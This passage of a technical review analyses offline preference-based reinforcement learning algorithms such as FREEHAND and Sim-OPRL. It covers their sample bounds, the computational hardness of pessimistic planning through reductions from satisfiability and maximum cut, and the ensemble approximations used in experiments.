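The lower bounds also leave the unlabelled term unsettled, because the state never changes during an episode in any of these instances, so there are no transitions to learn. An elementary argument fills part of this gap. Suppose one action leads to a payoff of $R$ with a probability slightly above or slightly below one half, another action leads to it with probability exactly one half, and the data contain the uncertain action in a fraction $1/C$ of the episodes. Avoiding a loss of $\varepsilon$ requires detecting a difference of $\varepsilon/R$ in probability, which takes on the order of $CR^2/\varepsilon^2$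 trajectories. In this example $C_P^2=C$, so the unlabelled count must include the factors $C_P^2$, $R^2$ and $1/\varepsilon^2$. Neither this example nor the theorems of Zhan and colleagues establish whether $H^2$ and the full logarithm are also necessary.

### Labels for single actions

Zhan and colleagues also study comparisons between two actions in the same state, assuming that people judge an action by its expected return if play is optimal from then on. Their algorithm for this case, FREEHAND-action, fits these judgements by maximum likelihood at each step and then takes the action with the highest estimate, so it doesn't have to solve a max–min problem.

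Greedy choices are safe here because the coverage assumption is stronger in one respect. In the states that the optimal policy visits, the data must cover every action, not just the optimal one, so no action can get a high estimate simply because it lacks data. The data may still omit states that the optimal policy never reaches.

The link constant is also smaller with action labels, because it depends on how much a single action can change the expected return rather than on the range of returns over a whole episode. For an episode of 20 steps with a reward of up to 1 at each, $\kappa$ is about 485 million. The corresponding constant for action labels is about 5 if no single action changes the expected return by more than 1.

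The rate depends on how often the best action is only narrowly better than another. Zhan and colleagues assume that the probability of a gap smaller than $\alpha$ is at most $(\alpha/\alpha_0)^\beta$ for some constants $\alpha_0$ and $\beta$. If there is always a clear gap, the number of labels grows as $1/\varepsilon$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for FREEHAND. The two rates are equal for $\beta=2$, and for $\beta=1$ the method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ action labels. It also needs a separate set of comparisons for each of the $H$ steps, from people who can tell how the best possible play would continue after each action.

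## Why planning over a confidence set is hard to compute

Zhan and colleagues remark that FREEHAND's max–min step is "computationally hard in general", but they give no theorem showing this. The step's difficulty depends on the rewards and transition models it optimizes over.

A huge number of policies does not by itself make planning hard. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, a deterministic policy that looks only at the current state and step has to fix 100 actions. There are $4^{100}$ such policies, or about $1.6\times10^{60}$. But if the reward and the transitions are known and every step has its own reward, nobody needs to go through them. Dynamic programming starts at the last step and works backwards, computing the best value obtainable from each state:

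$$V_h(s)=\max_a\Big[r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s')\Big].$$

Each of the 400 combinations of step, state and action needs a sum over 10 next states, so the calculation takes about 4,000 multiplications. This works because the best way to continue from a state does not depend on how the agent got there.

### Rewards for whole trajectories

FREEHAND also allows rewards that depend on the whole trajectory. Dynamic programming over states fails for such rewards, even if there is only one candidate reward. For example, suppose the action at step $i$ sets a logical variable $x_i$ to true or false, and after $n$ steps the trajectory earns 1 if the variables satisfy a given formula and 0 otherwise. The formula and the transitions are both known, so there is nothing to learn.

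Of the eight possible assignments, only true–true–false and false–false–true satisfy the formula "($x_1$ or not $x_2$) and ($x_2$ or $x_3$) and (not $x_1$ or not $x_3$)". The right second and third actions depend on the first, so a planner has to keep track of the history. Adding the history to the state turns the history-dependent reward into an ordinary reward at the last step, but the number of states then doubles with every step. With 50 variables there are about $10^{15}$ complete histories.

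A fast algorithm for this problem is unlikely to exist. The value of a policy in this problem is the probability that it produces a satisfying assignment. Suppose a fast algorithm always returned a policy within 0.4 of the best value. For a satisfiable formula, that policy would succeed at least 60% of the time, and ten runs would all fail with a probability of at most about 0.0001. Checking an assignment is quick, so running the policy ten times and checking each result would be a fast randomised method for satisfiability, and NP would equal RP.

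The same argument limits what other algorithms can guarantee. If the reward class contains only this reward, so does the confidence set, and FREEHAND's error bound is zero without any labels. Any algorithm with an equally general guarantee would have to find satisfying assignments, so no polynomial-time algorithm can match FREEHAND's guarantee for all trajectory rewards unless NP equals RP. The difficulty comes entirely from planning, since the reward is already known.

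Good data can remove this difficulty. Suppose the target policy always produces one particular satisfying assignment, and the per-trajectory coefficient $C_{TR}$ is 100. The reference policy then produces that assignment with probability 1/100, so at least one of 1,000 recorded trajectories contains it with probability 99.996%. A learner that knows the formula can find a satisfying assignment just by checking each recorded trajectory against it.

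### Many candidate rewards

With per-step rewards and known transitions, dynamic programming finds the best policy for any one reward. The max–min problem is different, because the least favourable reward depends on the policy. Linear programming can handle this if there are not too many states.

The idea is to describe a policy by its visit probabilities $d_h(s,a)$. These obey linear equations, since the probability of being in a state at step $h+1$ equals the total probability of moving there from step $h$:

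$$\sum_a d_{h+1}(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}d_h(s,a)\,P_h(s'\mid s,a).$$

The value of a policy is linear in $d$ as well. According to *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, it is well known that a linear program solves ordinary Markov decision processes in polynomial time. To plan for the worst of several rewards, one adds a variable $t$ for the worst-case advantage and one constraint per candidate:

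$$\max_{d,\,t}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{h,s,a}d_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a)-V_r^\mu\ \ge\ t\quad\text{for every }r\in\hat{\mathcal R}.$$

In the example with 10 states, this program has 401 unknowns.

Whether the policy may randomise can affect how hard planning is. Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that planning against just two candidate models is NP-hard for deterministic policies that depend on the current state and step. The proof uses the partition problem, the problem of deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. At step $t$ the planner puts the number $w_t$ into one of two groups. The loss is the sum of the first group under one model and the sum of the second under the other, so the worst-case loss is the larger sum. The planner can reduce it to half the total only if an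 equal split exists.

Li's two candidates are transition models, but the construction also works with known transitions and two candidate rewards. A policy that tosses a coin at every step has an expected cost of exactly half the total under both candidates, so the instance is trivial once randomisation is allowed. FREEHAND allows randomised policies, so Li's theorem does not show that FREEHAND's planning step is hard.

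### Classes without convex structure

A linear program with one constraint per candidate reward is too large to solve when there are $2^{100}$ candidates, but the planner can add constraints as they are needed. It solves the program for a short list of rewards, finds the reward in the confidence set that is least favourable to the resulting policy, adds it to the list and solves again. Suitable versions of this scheme need only a polynomial number of rounds. Planning with per-step rewards, known transitions and a moderate number of states is therefore oracle-efficient, with an oracle that finds the least favourable reward for a given policy.

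How hard that routine is to compute depends on the reward class. For linear rewards under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-likelihood is concave in the parameters, so the confidence set is convex and standard solvers find the minimum quickly. For a neural network, the confidence set and the function to minimise are generally non-convex, so a solver may stop at a reward other than the least favourable one. It then overestimates the policy's worst-case value, and the guarantee no longer holds.

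For arbitrary classes, this inner minimum is NP-hard. Suppose 100 on/off switches specify a reward, and the return of one trajectory is 0 if the switches satisfy a certain formula and 1 otherwise. If that trajectory never occurs in the data, the labels do not restrict the switches. Finding the least favourable reward for a policy that produces the trajectory then requires finding switch settings that satisfy the formula, if any exist. This proves that no method is fast for every class, but not that the minimum is hard for a particular network trained on real comparisons.

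Zhan and colleagues sketch a practical shortcut in which the penalty is a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ times the amount by which a reward's log-likelihood falls below the best. Some $\lambda$ normally gives the same minimum as the constraint if the class is convex, but there may be no such $\lambda$ if it is non-convex, as the three-candidate example below shows.

| Candidate | Shortfall in log-likelihood | Advantage of the policy over $\mu$ |
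|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | 0.4 |
| C | 10 | −0.5 |

With a slack of 5, the confidence set contains A and B, and the worst case is B, at 0.4. The penalised version minimises the advantage plus $\lambda$ times the shortfall. It selects C when $\lambda$ is below 0.1, A when $\lambda$ is above 0.1, and either at 0.1, but never B. It therefore either evaluates the policy under C, which the data have excluded, or uses A and misses the worst case.

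Any algorithm that fits a network by maximum likelihood must solve a non-convex problem, including APPO, which avoids the max–min step. FREEHAND must also solve a constrained minimization problem that changes with each candidate policy.

### Transitions linked across states

If the transitions are unknown too, the result depends on whether the confidence set links the transition probabilities of different states. Researchers have studied this question since well before FREEHAND in robust Markov decision processes, where the planner is given only a set of possible transition models. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines a set as s-rectangular if one can choose each state's transition probabilities independently of those for other states.

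Dynamic programming still works for such sets, provided each state's set is convex and the reward is known. At each state, the planner chooses action probabilities $p$ for the worst transition probabilities in that state's own set $\mathcal P_{h,s}$:

$$V_h(s)=\max_{p}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P_{h,s}}\ \sum_a p(a)\Big[r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid a)\,V_{h+1}(s')\Big].$$

In a non-rectangular set, the choices constrain each other. For example, two states may share an unknown parameter, so that a value that is bad for one is good for the other. The recursion still uses the worst value for each state separately, so it solves the problem for the rectangular hull, the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) points out that this gives only a bound on the true worst case and an overly cautious policy.

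Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) used much the same two steps as FREEHAND, but with known rewards. They derived a confidence region for the transition probabilities from an observed history, then looked for the policy with the best worst-case value over that region. They proved that this is NP-hard for general sets, even convex ones. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the instance used in the proof. It has only one action, so there is no policy to choose, and a vector of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, subject to linear constraints, determines all the transitions. Computing the worst-case value amounts to deciding whether the constraints have a solution made up of zeros and ones, so even evaluating a single policy is NP-hard.

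This theorem does not quite apply to FREEHAND-transition. Its confidence set for each step limits only the total loss in log-likelihood, so a model that fits badly in one state has less room to fit badly in another. This limit links the states within a step but not different steps, whereas in the instance of Wiesemann and colleagues a single vector determines the whole process.

The worst case can depend on whether the model is fixed or may change at every step. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example with two states and a reward of 1 whenever the process stays in the same state. One model always moves the process to the first state, and the other always moves it to the second. If one model, or a fixed mixture of the two, applies throughout, the process must sometimes stay in the same state, so the expected return is positive. If the model may change at every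 step, alternating between the two keeps the return at zero.

Li's hardness proof also fails when the model can change between steps. Whichever group the planner chooses for a number, the least favourable model adds that number to the loss. Every deterministic policy then has a loss equal to the sum of all the numbers, so the planning problem no longer encodes the partition problem.

### Links within one step

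Planning is NP-hard even when the only links are within a single step, as a simple reduction from satisfiability shows. The reduction starts from a formula with $n$ variables in which each clause joins three different variables, any of which may be negated, with "or".

In the start state, the agent can take a safe action, which gives a reward of $1/(2n)$ and ends the episode, or a risky one, which leads to one of $2n$ states $T_1,F_1,\dots,T_n,F_n$. The risky action reaches $T_i$ with probability $\xi_i/n$ and $F_i$ with probability $(1-\xi_i)/n$. At the next step, the agent receives a reward of 1 with probability $1-\eta_i$ from $T_i$ and with probability $\eta_i$ from $F_i$.

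The numbers $\xi_i$ and $\eta_i$ are unknown. Each can be anything between 0 and 1, except that every clause of the formula imposes a linear constraint on the $\xi_i$. For instance, the clause "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$" becomes $\xi_1+(1-\xi_2)+\xi_3\ge1$. The allowed values of the $\xi_i$ form a convex set, as do those of the $\eta_i$, and the choice of one does not restrict the other. The only link between different states is that $T_i$ and $F_i$, which belong to the same step, share $\eta_i$.

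The risky action is worth

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[\xi_i(1-\eta_i)+(1-\xi_i)\eta_i\big].$$

The worst-case $\eta_i$ is 1 if $\xi_i$ is above one half and 0 if it is below. The worst case is then the average of $\min(\xi_i,1-\xi_i)$, which is zero only if every $\xi_i$ is 0 or 1. If an assignment satisfies the formula, setting the $\xi_i$ to it meets all the constraints and makes the worst case 0.

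If no assignment satisfies the formula, rounding each entry of any permitted $\xi$ to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives an assignment that violates some clause. Each of the three terms in that clause's constraint was therefore at most $1/2$ before rounding, and the constraint requires their sum to be at least 1. Because each term is at most $1/2$, it equals $\min(\xi_i,1-\xi_i)$ for its variable, so the average of $\min(\xi_i,1-\xi_i)$ over all $n$ variables is at least $1/n$.

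With $n = 20$ variables, the risky action has a worst case of 0 if the formula is satisfiable and at least 0.05 if it is not, while the safe action yields 0.025. The max–min policy therefore takes the safe action exactly when the formula is satisfiable. An approximate solution is also enough to determine satisfiability, because any policy whose worst case is within $1/(6n)$ of the best possible takes the better action at least two thirds of the time.

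These sets can occur in FREEHAND-transition. If the reference policy always took the safe action, the data contain no information about $\xi$ or $\eta$, and the confidence sets contain every candidate. Realizability also holds, for example if every true $\xi_i$ and $\eta_i$ is one half. Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm can carry out the planning step for all convex model classes unless P equals NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Zhan and colleagues' remark is correct for unknown transitions, even when the per-step rewards are known and the number of states is moderate.

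Preference learning can be hard to compute even when the transition set is rectangular. If $T_i$ and $F_i$ in the example instead pay $1-\eta_i$ and $\eta_i$ for certain, the uncertainty about $\eta$ is in the reward. Only the risky action then has unknown transitions, so the transition set is rectangular. The formula for the value is the same, and the joint minimum over rewards and transitions is still NP-hard. The reward class links the states in this example, but preference labels can also link them. Each label carries information about the sums of rewards along two trajectories, so a higher estimate for one state can force a lower estimate for another.

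### Paying for rectangular sets with data

When the rewards are known, replacing each transition set with its rectangular hull makes dynamic programming possible again, but it can require more data. Suppose a step has 10 states with one action each, every state leads to one of two successors with equal probability, and the data contain 1,000 transitions from each state. With a slack of 5, the log-likelihood of a model in the original set, summed over all 10 states, is at most 5 below that of the best fit. The $L_1$ error in the model's transition probabilities, averaged over the states, is then at most about 0.03.

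In the rectangular hull, each state can use the whole slack of 5 by itself, and the average error can reach 0.1. With $S$ equally common states, the error grows by a factor of $\sqrt S$, and offsetting that increase takes $S$ times as much data.

If the class contains all possible transition tables, the algorithm can avoid most of this loss by building a separate set for each state from that state's data alone. Each set needs much less slack because it only has to contain the true probabilities for one state.

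Using a separate confidence set for each state does not work well for the problems where people use neural networks. Most states in those problems occur in the data once or never, and a set built from one observation excludes very little. A neural network is useful because what it learns in one state also applies to others, and using separate sets discards that information.

### A hard step or a hard problem

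The reduction from satisfiability shows that FREEHAND-transition's planning step is hard, but the learning task in that example is trivial. The data cover only the safe action, so $C_P$ is infinite for every policy that ever takes the risky action, and FREEHAND's bound is useful only for the policy that always takes the safe one. An algorithm that copies the reference policy achieves the same guarantee without planning. To prove that learning is hard, one has to show that every algorithm with the desired guarantee needs a lot of computation, including algorithms that never construct a confidence set.

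*Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (Karimi and Tan, 2025) proves a result of this kind for a different problem. The learner receives a set of policies and $d$ features, and the expected future reward of every policy in the set is linear in the features. The learner can query a simulator at any state and action, and it observes rewards directly. It must find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one in the set. The proof reduces a version of satisfiability to this problem, showing that it is NP-hard for $\varepsilon\le0.05$ when the policies in the set always take the action with the highest linear score.

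They prove an exponential lower bound on running time for policies that choose actions at random with probabilities that depend on such scores. The proof relies on the randomised exponential time hypothesis, which Kane and colleagues also assumed. Under this hypothesis, there is a constant $c>0$ such that no randomised algorithm with error probability at most one third solves satisfiability with three variables per clause and $v$ variables in time $2^{cv}$. The lower bound for learning is exponential in roughly $d^{1/3}$, so the exponent is on the order of 100 for a million features, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Efficient algorithms with simulator access do exist if the values of all policies, not just those in the given set, are linear in the features.

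The theorem does not automatically extend to offline preference learning, even though an offline learner has no simulator and sees no rewards. Offline guarantees assume that the data cover a good policy, and in the formula example with $C_{TR}=100$, such data contained the solution. A hardness proof for this setting would need data that cover the target policy well enough to keep the sample bound small, without making a good policy easy to compute.

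It would also have to apply to typical datasets. NP-hardness requires only that some inputs are hard, while a learner receives random data and is allowed to fail on an unlucky draw. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reviews how statisticians argue for such gaps between what the data permit and what fast algorithms achieve. One method is to reduce from a problem believed to be hard on average, such as finding a planted clique (a group of fully connected nodes hidden in a random graph). Another is to prove that a restricted family of algorithms fails.

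Results of the second kind can be misleading. Maleki and colleagues describe recovering a hidden signal from noisy four-dimensional arrays with $p$ entries along each side. For symmetric arrays, algorithms that access the data only through noisy averages need on the order of $p^3$ samples to succeed with polynomially many queries. Spectral methods, which use eigenvalues or singular values, also run quickly and succeed with about $p^2$ samples. For $p=100$, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 samples instead of a million. The lower bound holds for the algorithms it covers, but it greatly overstates the difficulty of the problem.

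Neither Zhan and colleagues nor Kang and Oh prove a formal gap of this kind for offline preference learning. The formula example rules out a fast algorithm that matches FREEHAND on all trajectory rewards, but only because planning is hard for some of those rewards. For per-step rewards over a moderate number of states, planning with a known model is easy. Checking every policy or model still takes exponential time there, but that is not a proven lower bound for every algorithm that needs as little data as FREEHAND.

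## Confidence widths in linear models and in Sim-OPRL

Zhu and colleagues study the case where rewards are linear in known features and the transitions are known. Pessimistic planning then keeps its sample bound and runs quickly. Their confidence set is an ellipsoid, and a short formula gives any policy's worst-case value over it, so the algorithm does not have to search through rewards.

A linear reward has the form $r_\theta(s,a)=\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$, where the $d$ features $\phi$ are known and the weights $\theta$ are unknown. Summing the features over a trajectory's steps gives $\phi(\tau)$, and averaging $\phi(\tau)$ over the trajectories a policy $\pi$ produces gives the policy's expected features $x_\pi$. The policy's value is $\theta^\top x_\pi$, so two policies with the same expected features have the same value under every candidate reward.

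### The ellipsoid and its worst case

A labelled pair affects the likelihood only through the difference in features, $z_i=\phi(\tau^{i,1})-\phi(\tau^{i,0})$. The matrix

$$\Sigma=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M z_iz_i^\top$$

measures how well the $M$ pairs cover each direction in feature space. Write $\|x\|_\Sigma=\sqrt{x^\top\Sigma x}$ for the length of a vector in the corresponding norm.

The distance between the fitted weights $\hat\theta$ and the true weights $\theta^\star$ depends on the slope and the curvature of the average negative log-likelihood. Its slope at $\theta^\star$ is an average of $M$ random terms with mean zero, so it is of order $\sqrt{d/M}$. Its curvature is at least $\Sigma/\kappa$, because the preference curve has slope at least $1/\kappa$. The minimum can therefore be no further from $\theta^\star$ than about the slope divided by the curvature:

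$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_\Sigma\ \le\ C\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{M}}.$$

To handle directions that no comparison covers, Zhu and colleagues replace $\Sigma$ with $A=\Sigma+\lambda I$ and enlarge the radius to $f=C\sqrt{\kappa^2(d+\ln(1/\delta))/M+\lambda B^2}$, where $B$ bounds the length of $\theta^\star$. The confidence set contains every $\theta$ with $\|\theta-\hat\theta\|_A\le f$. This ellipsoid is narrow in directions with many comparisons and wide in the others.

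Let $v$ be the feature vector of a reference, and let $g=x_\pi-v$. The substitution $u=A^{1/2}(\theta-\hat\theta)$ turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius $f$, and the advantage of the policy becomes $\hat\theta^\top g+u^\top A^{-1/2}g$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second term is smallest when $u$ points in the direction opposite to $A^{-1/2}g$. This gives

$$\min_\theta\ \theta^\top(x_\pi-v)\ =\ \hat\theta^\top(x_\pi-v)\ -\ f\,\|x_\pi-v\|_{A^{-1}}.$$

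The formula ignores the bound $B$ on the weights, so it may be slightly too pessimistic, but it never overstates the worst case.

As a numerical example, let W be the trajectory that the reference policy usually produces. Relative to W, trajectory X has features $(1,0)$ and trajectory Y has features $(0,1)$. Suppose 64% of the labelled pairs compare X with W, 4% compare Y with W, and the rest compare W with itself. Then $\Sigma$ has 0.64 and 0.04 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let $\lambda=0$, $f=0.1$ and $\hat\theta=(0.5,\,0.8)$.

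| Policy | Estimated advantage over W | Norm | Worst-case advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.375 |
| Always Y | 0.80 | 5.00 | 0.300 |
| X 77% of the time, Y 23% | 0.569 | 1.50 | 0.419 |

A greedy policy chooses Y. The pessimistic criterion ranks the mixture first, X second and Y third. The least favourable weights are $(0.375,\,0.8)$ for X and $(0.5,\,0.3)$ for Y. The ellipse does not contain $(0.375,\,0.3)$, so no plausible reward gives both X and Y their worst values.

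### Maximising a concave function

The worst-case advantage is a linear function of $x_\pi$ minus a norm. Norms are convex, so the result is concave, and every local maximum is a global one.

With a moderate number of states, $x_\pi$ is linear in the visit probabilities $d_h(s,a)$. The linear program for pessimistic planning had one constraint for each candidate reward. Here the ellipsoid contains infinitely many rewards, but a single norm constraint covers them all. The result is a second-order cone program, which standard solvers handle in polynomial time.

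If there are too many states to list, an algorithm can repeatedly move $\theta$ a small step in the direction that hurts the current policy and plan for the new reward, then average the resulting policies. The average approaches the max–min policy, so an ordinary planner is enough.

Linearity in $\theta$ does not make planning easier if the features are hard to plan for. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) allows features of a whole trajectory that do not split into per-step terms. Such a feature can encode the earlier satisfiability example, so planning remains hard.

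The loss relative to a target policy $\pi^\star$ is at most the extent of the ellipsoid in that policy's direction, $2f\|x_{\pi^\star}-v\|_{A^{-1}}$. In the example, this bound is 0.25 if X is the target and 1.0 if Y is. Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound for single-step problems. If the norm can be as large as $\Lambda$ and $M is large enough, every algorithm has a loss of at least order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/M}$ on some problem. They call their method optimal up to constant factors, but this treats $\kappa$ as a constant, and $\kappa$ does not appear in the lower bound.

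The choice of $v$ can decide whether the bound is useful. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two actions whose features are $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Every comparison between them has a feature difference of $(0,1)$ or its negative, so the data never cover the first coordinate. For $\lambda=0.01$, the norm of $(1,1)$ is about 10, but subtracting $v=(1,0)$ reduces it to just below 1. Without the subtraction, the bound stays at the order of $B$ however much data is collected, because the radius contains $\sqrt\lambda B$ and the norm contains $1/\sqrt\lambda$. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as $v$.

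### Maximising a convex function

An algorithm that can choose what to compare should look for the pair of policies about which the data give the least information. It uses the same norm, but now maximises it:

$$\max_{\pi,\pi'}\ \|x_\pi-x_{\pi'}\|_{A^{-1}}.$$

In the example, the norm is 1.25 for X against W, 5 for Y against W and 5.15 for X against Y, so the algorithm would request a comparison of X with Y. When there are few trajectories, it can check every pair. In general, though, it has to maximise a convex function, which can have a local maximum at each of exponentially many deterministic policies.

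Kang and Oh call this step computationally intractable, both in the work of Pacchiano and colleagues and in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023), whose method gathers exploratory trajectories before anyone labels them. They do not cite a hardness theorem, but exact maximisation can be shown to be NP-hard by a short reduction from the maximum cut problem, which is to divide the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups.

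The transitions are known, and each step has only one state. At step $i$, the agent puts node $i$ into one of the two groups. Each edge has one feature, to which its two nodes contribute $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$ each. The signs are chosen so that the contributions cancel if the nodes are in the same group and add up to $\pm1$ otherwise. Before any comparisons, $A$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the squared norm of the difference between a trajectory and its mirror image, with the groups swapped, is proportional to the number of edges between the groups. No other pair of policies does better than the best mirrored pair, so the maximisation solves the maximum cut problem.

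An approximate maximum is easier to find. In coordinates that turn the ellipsoid into a ball, a vector's length is at most $\sqrt d$ times its largest coordinate. Maximising the difference between two policies in one coordinate requires solving two ordinary planning problems, so solving $2d$ of them yields a pair whose difference has a norm at least $1/\sqrt d$ of the maximum. In a standard analysis, this approximation could increase the required number of comparisons by a factor of up to $d$. The method does not work for algorithms that search only among policies they have not yet ruled out, because an ordinary planner cannot enforce that restriction.

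Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, avoid the search over pairs by adding Gaussian noise to the fitted reward weights, with more noise in directions that past comparisons cover poorly. Their algorithm adds similar noise to its estimates of future value, then plans with dynamic programming. The noise sometimes makes a poorly understood policy look attractive, so the algorithm tries it. If the transitions are also linear in the features and the number of actions is finite, the method runs in polynomial time under the Bradley–Terry model. Its total loss over $T$ episodes can grow as $\sqrt T$, with a factor of $d^3H^{5/2}$ that Wu and Sun say may be loose. The method has to act in the environment, so it cannot replace an offline algorithm.

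### Sim-OPRL: labels for simulated trajectories

Sim-OPRL combines pessimism with this kind of exploration, but explores only inside a learned model and never acts in the real environment. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024), the algorithm starts with unlabelled trajectories and a person who can answer new questions. It is not strictly offline, because it chooses the comparisons during training.

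It first fits a transition model $\hat P$ to the unlabelled trajectories and builds a confidence set $\hat{\mathcal P}$ of models that fit almost as well. Then it repeats the following steps:

1. Build a confidence set $\hat{\mathcal R}$ of rewards from the labels collected so far.
2. Find the best policy for each reward in that set, using a pessimistic transition model. These policies are the candidates.
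3. Choose the two candidates whose simulated trajectories have the most uncertain comparison.
4. Simulate one trajectory from each, and ask the person which is better.

The pessimism about transitions keeps the simulations away from behaviour that the model cannot predict. The choice of pair is optimistic about rewards, since it favours policies that may still turn out to be the best. Pace and colleagues measure uncertainty by widths, which are the largest disagreements between two members of a confidence set:

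$$u_r(\tau)=\sup_{r,\,q\,\in\,\hat{\mathcal R}}\big(r(\tau)-q(\tau)\big),\qquad u_P(s,a)=R\,\sup_{P,\,Q\,\in\,\hat{\mathcal P}}\ \sum_{s'}\big|P(s'\mid s,a)-Q(s'\mid s,a)\big|.$$

A third width, used to choose pairs, is the largest disagreement about the probability that one trajectory is preferred to another. After the last label, the algorithm returns the policy with the highest simulated value of $\hat r(\tau)-u_r(\tau)-\sum_h u_P(s_h,a_h)$. If both confidence sets contain the true models, this penalised value is a lower bound on the policy's true value.

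Subtracting widths is more cautious than solving the max–min problem. With the reference subtracted, the width for the ellipsoid is $2f\|\phi(\tau)-v\|_{A^{-1}}$, twice the penalty of Zhu and colleagues. This width is 0.25 for X and 1.0 for Y. The penalty for a mixture of X and Y is the average of the two widths, and it is no lower even though no reward is bad for both. If the reference is not subtracted, $u_r$ also includes disagreement about the overall level of returns, which comparisons cannot remove. Pace and colleagues subtract a reference value in their proofs, but not in their algorithm's penalty.

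For a general class, the supremum has no closed form, so each width requires a constrained maximisation over two models. This problem is non-convex for neural networks, and $u_P$ needs a separate maximisation for every state and action. Computing the reward width is NP-hard for arbitrary classes, and the reward widths must be recomputed when new labels change $\hat{\mathcal R}$. As with FREEHAND's inner minimum, a solver that stops too early makes the result too optimistic. Choosing the most uncertain pair of candidates also requires solving an exploration problem like the convex maximisation above.

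### A bound that omits coverage of the reward

Let $N_s$ be the number of recorded transitions, which is $H$ times the number of unlabelled trajectories. For finite classes, the theorem of Pace and colleagues states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V^{\pi^\star}-V^{\hat\pi}\ \le\ \underbrace{HR\,C_P\sqrt{\frac{c\ln(H|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{N_s}}}_{\varepsilon_P}\ +\ 2\kappa\sqrt{\frac{c\ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{M}}.$$

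The transition term is almost the same as in FREEHAND's bound, but it requires $H$ times fewer trajectories. Pace and colleagues assume a single transition model for all steps, so each trajectory provides $H$ observations of it.

The reward term contains no coefficient for how well the recorded trajectories cover the target policy. In the earlier example with trajectories A and B, the reference policy produced B only once in 2,000 trajectories, so almost all labels on recorded pairs were wasted. If the model can simulate B, every label can compare A with B. In the analysis by Pace and colleagues, the coverage coefficient is still needed when the labels are on recorded trajectories, as in OPRL, an earlier method by Shin and colleagues.

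The bound on the number of labels needed to reach a total error of $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $1/(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_P)^2$, so it grows as the transition model gets worse. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, this factor is 100 with a perfect model ($\varepsilon_P=0$), 400 with $\varepsilon_P=0.05$, and 10,000 with $\varepsilon_P=0.09$.

However, the theorem cannot hold for every reward class. For example, suppose the agent can produce any of a million trajectories, one with a return of 1 and the rest with a return of 0. If the reward class has one candidate for each possible location of the good trajectory, $\ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)$ is only about 17 for $\delta=0.05$. For $\varepsilon=0.5$, the reward term is then about $7{,}000c$ labels. But until a comparison includes the good trajectory, both returns are 0 and the labels are random. Even 100,000 comparisons include at most 200,000 trajectories,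 so they miss the good one with a probability of at least 80%. No fixed $c$ is large enough for every such class, because the required number of labels grows in proportion to the number of trajectories, while the bound grows only with its logarithm.

The proof bounds the average error of each candidate reward separately, then applies that bound to the average width. But the width on each pair depends on whichever candidates disagree most on that pair. In the example, every wrong candidate errs on only two trajectories, yet together the candidates leave almost every trajectory uncertain. For linear rewards, the average width is at most about $\sqrt d$ times the error bound for a single candidate, so correcting this step would multiply the number of labels by up to $d$. For general classes, the bound needs some measure of how many independent ways the candidates can disagree. FREEHAND's bound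 does not have this problem, because its coefficient $C_r$ grows with the number of trajectories in such an example. Kang and Oh's claim that Sim-OPRL and FREEHAND have the same label bound therefore needs qualification.

### Five networks in place of a confidence set

In their experiments, Pace and colleagues replace each confidence set with an ensemble of five models, each trained from a different random starting point on a different resample of the data. They use the average of the five predictions as the estimate and the largest difference between any two as the width, so computing a width requires comparing only ten pairs of predictions. Each of the five reward models has one candidate policy. The algorithm simulates ten trajectories from each policy and requests a label for the pair of trajectories whose comparison is most uncertain.

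The final policy maximises

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_h \hat r(s_h,a_h)-\lambda_r u_r(s_h,a_h)-\lambda_P u_P(s_h,a_h)\Big]$$

in the learned model, with weights $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_P$ that the user sets by hand. The penalties are ordinary per-step rewards, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can solve this problem. All the experiments together took less than 72 hours on two 64-core processors or one consumer graphics card.

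With this approximation, the true models are no longer guaranteed to lie in the confidence sets. Five networks trained on similar data can make the same wrong prediction, especially where there are no data, and the width is then close to zero. The penalised value is a lower bound on the true value only if the widths are large enough to cover the errors, which Pace and colleagues have to assume. They set $\lambda_r=0.1$ in two environments, which deducts only a tenth of the reward width, so the lower bound does not follow even if one of the five networks gives the true reward. Their choice of $\lambda_P=0.5$ in the same environments is easier to defend, because if returns lie between 0 and $R$, changing a transition distribution by $L_1$ distance $x$ changes the expected return by at most $Rx/2$.

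The sample bound does not carry over either. Its proof assumes that the candidate policies include the best policy for the true reward in the pessimistic model, which five reward models cannot guarantee. Standard training may also fail to find the best policy for the penalised reward.

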